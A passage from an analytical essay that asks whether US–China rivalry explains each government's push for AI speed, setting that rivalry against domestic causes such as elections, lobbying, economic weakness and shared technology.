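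"Fiction" is too strong a word for the rivalry as a whole. China's 2017 national AI plan described the technology as a new focus of international competition. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. Rendall and colleagues are more careful than Ó hÉigeartaigh. They say only that China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

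The two governments seem to fear different things. American officials worry that China will overtake them, which is a reason to build more powerful models quickly. Chinese officials worry that the United States will cut off their supplies, which is a reason to make chips at home, even if that slows progress for a few years.

A race can also begin because one side believes there is one. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that race talk encourages officials to interpret even precautionary measures as strategic moves (Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*). Chinese newspapers did this in September 2026, when they treated Amodei's call for a slowdown as a plan to preserve American dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 said the opening line of the AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only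 one person's account, but it describes how the second premise could become true if it was false at first.

### Do policy changes follow the rival's moves?

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model cannot have been the reason Trump revoked Biden's AI order, although both happened on 20 January 2025. The Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform. They objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and the platform's passage on AI did not mention China. Trump signed the replacement order on 23 January, four days before R1 caused a crash in American technology shares. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

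The timing of Chinese policy also does not fit the race-pressure argument well. In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from Taiwan's leading chipmaker. According to Chan, this and later American controls shocked the Chinese government. Yet in late 2020 Beijing began a crackdown on its technology companies that lasted about two years. If such pressure made Beijing favour speed in everything, it should have given those companies more freedom.

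The crackdown eased as the economy weakened and ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT alarmed China's leaders partly because it was American, but it was also a technical advance that any government would have noticed. The timing therefore doesn't show whether they acted out of fear of a rival or interest in a new technology.

Premier Li Qiang launched AI Plus in March 2024 as a policy for economic growth. The State Council approved the detailed programme on 31 July 2025, eight days after the US AI Action Plan appeared. The programme is unlikely to have been a reply to the US plan, because eight days is too short to plan for six fields of the economy and consult the ministries involved.

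China also added rules while the rivalry grew, including labels for AI content, larger fines and duties for providers of AI companions. None of these rules slows the training of frontier models, where a race would matter most, so a supporter of the race-pressure argument could discount them. Throughout this period, however, the CAC has kept its power to delay a chatbot's release.

Chips are the best case for the third premise. China's plans to build a chip industry are decades old, but Chan says that the American controls made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips, and by 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41%. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers also responded by building models that need less computing power. But rivalry made China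 choose independence over speed when Washington allowed H200 sales. Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese suppliers, which left Chinese laboratories with fewer good chips.

The most direct evidence on the American side comes from May 2026, when Trump postponed his order on voluntary reviews of new models. Lawfare reports that he said "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also attributes the delay to concern about China. But Trump signed a nearly identical version twelve days later, so this concern delayed the policy without changing it much.

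He gave the same reason when he rejected a slowdown in September, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Politicians can give a popular reason for something they want to do anyway, so it helps to look at cases where acting on the reason would have cost money. In one such case, Trump allowed the H200 sales. Refusing them would have protected the American lead but cost Nvidia billions and the government its 25% fee.

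### Explanations at home

#### A new president

The change of president best explains American policy in early 2025. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order and did so on his first day in office. The change doesn't explain why, in 2026, the same administration held back two of Anthropic's models and agreed to an AI dialogue with China.

#### Lobbying

AI companies have used the rivalry in their lobbying for years. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times.

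These examples come from Transformer, which also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Transformer is not a neutral observer, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that the article says helped shape Biden's approach to China.

Lobbying and rivalry are largely compatible explanations. Lobbyists' warnings about China are persuasive because many officials already worry about it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), says that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

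But the companies don't all want the same policies. Anthropic favoured tighter chip controls and Nvidia looser ones. In September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories supported a slowdown, and Trump refused. He agreed instead with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks, who said that Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. Lobbying may explain how some people got access to Trump, but not why he preferred their advice to that of other companies that also had money and access.

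Competition among American companies could also keep frontier development fast, even without a Chinese threat. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers and investors if every Chinese laboratory closed.

#### Slow growth in China

Economic weakness explains much of China's turn to AI adoption. According to Just Security, Beijing also wanted to revive venture capital. Transformer describes growth and demographic problems as the most urgent reasons for AI Plus. China's ageing population and shrinking workforce give it a reason to buy robots regardless of US policy.

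The pursuit of growth explains China's chip policy less well. A government that cared only about growth would let its companies buy the best chips available, but Beijing has sometimes stopped Chinese companies from buying them.

#### Copying

Each government has also borrowed from the other. China's rare-earth rules follow the model of US export controls, and Washington took a stake in Intel, much as Beijing does in Chinese chipmakers. The AI Action Plan endorsed open-weight models six months after DeepSeek's R1 showed how popular they could be, although Biden's officials had decided against restricting them before R1 was released.

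Copying supports the race-pressure argument only if a government borrows a method because it fears losing. It may instead have noticed that the method works. Governments rarely state in official documents where an idea came from, so their motives are usually a guess.

#### The same technology

Both governments had to respond to the same inventions. Both wrote rules in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. As agents improved, Beijing published its policy on them on 8 May 2026, and Trump signed his order on models with advanced cyber abilities on 2 June. Each government could see, without watching the other, that agents could break into computer systems.

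Most of the national strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's study aimed at AI leadership, although few of those countries could realistically overtake the United States or China. Evidently, many governments want to speed up AI even when they are not in a two-way race, but this count of strategies does not measure how hard they would push if they were.

The evidence supports the fourth premise for chips but not for the two changes most often cited as signs of a race. Election promises largely explain the end of Biden's order, and economic needs largely explain AI Plus. Rivalry probably affected how urgently both governments acted and how they justified their actions, especially in Washington.

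### Does the type of government matter?

The United States is a democracy and China is a party-state. If both choose speed, outside pressure may matter more than the difference between their political systems. Comparing two very different countries that adopt the same policy can help rule out causes found in only one of them. But the United States and China share at least two possible causes, their rivalry and the arrival of powerful AI, and comparing only these two countries cannot show how much each cause matters.

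Researchers would need to compare the US and China with countries that have access to the technology but are not in the contest, such as Britain and Japan. If those countries sped up just as much, the technology would be the better explanation. If they sped up less, rivalry would look more important, although smaller countries also have less money and fewer AI companies, which could explain some of the difference.

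Each country's history shows that the type of government does not determine AI policy. The United States was a democracy both when it imposed the reporting duty and when it removed it. The Communist Party ran both the crackdown on technology companies and the adoption drive that followed.

Public opinion does not explain the preference for speed either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between regulations with different features. On average they preferred safety to innovation. The Chinese results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant (p = 0.072). In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered American voters, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

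RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, however, concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. The two American surveys can both be right, because people may value the lead and still be willing to give up some of it for safety. If Washington did what most voters wanted, it would probably be more cautious than it is.

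Elections can still narrow that gap, because voters can replace politicians who ignore them. American states also keep safeguards that a president wants to remove. California's SB 53 stayed in force despite the White House's campaign against state AI laws. Courts could strike down a state safety law or a federal restriction on AI.

China has no comparable check on its central leadership. Beijing could override a province's safety law. It could also slow AI down, as it did with other technology businesses after 2020, and no province or court could prevent it. Just Security notes that central directives can spread quickly through China's provinces and companies, although follow-through is uneven.

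These differences would matter if a serious accident convinced both governments to slow down. Beijing could order its ministries and state-owned companies to stop, and would then have to make sure local officials obeyed. Washington could use export-control law against a particular model, as it did in June 2026, but would probably need an act of Congress for a general pause.
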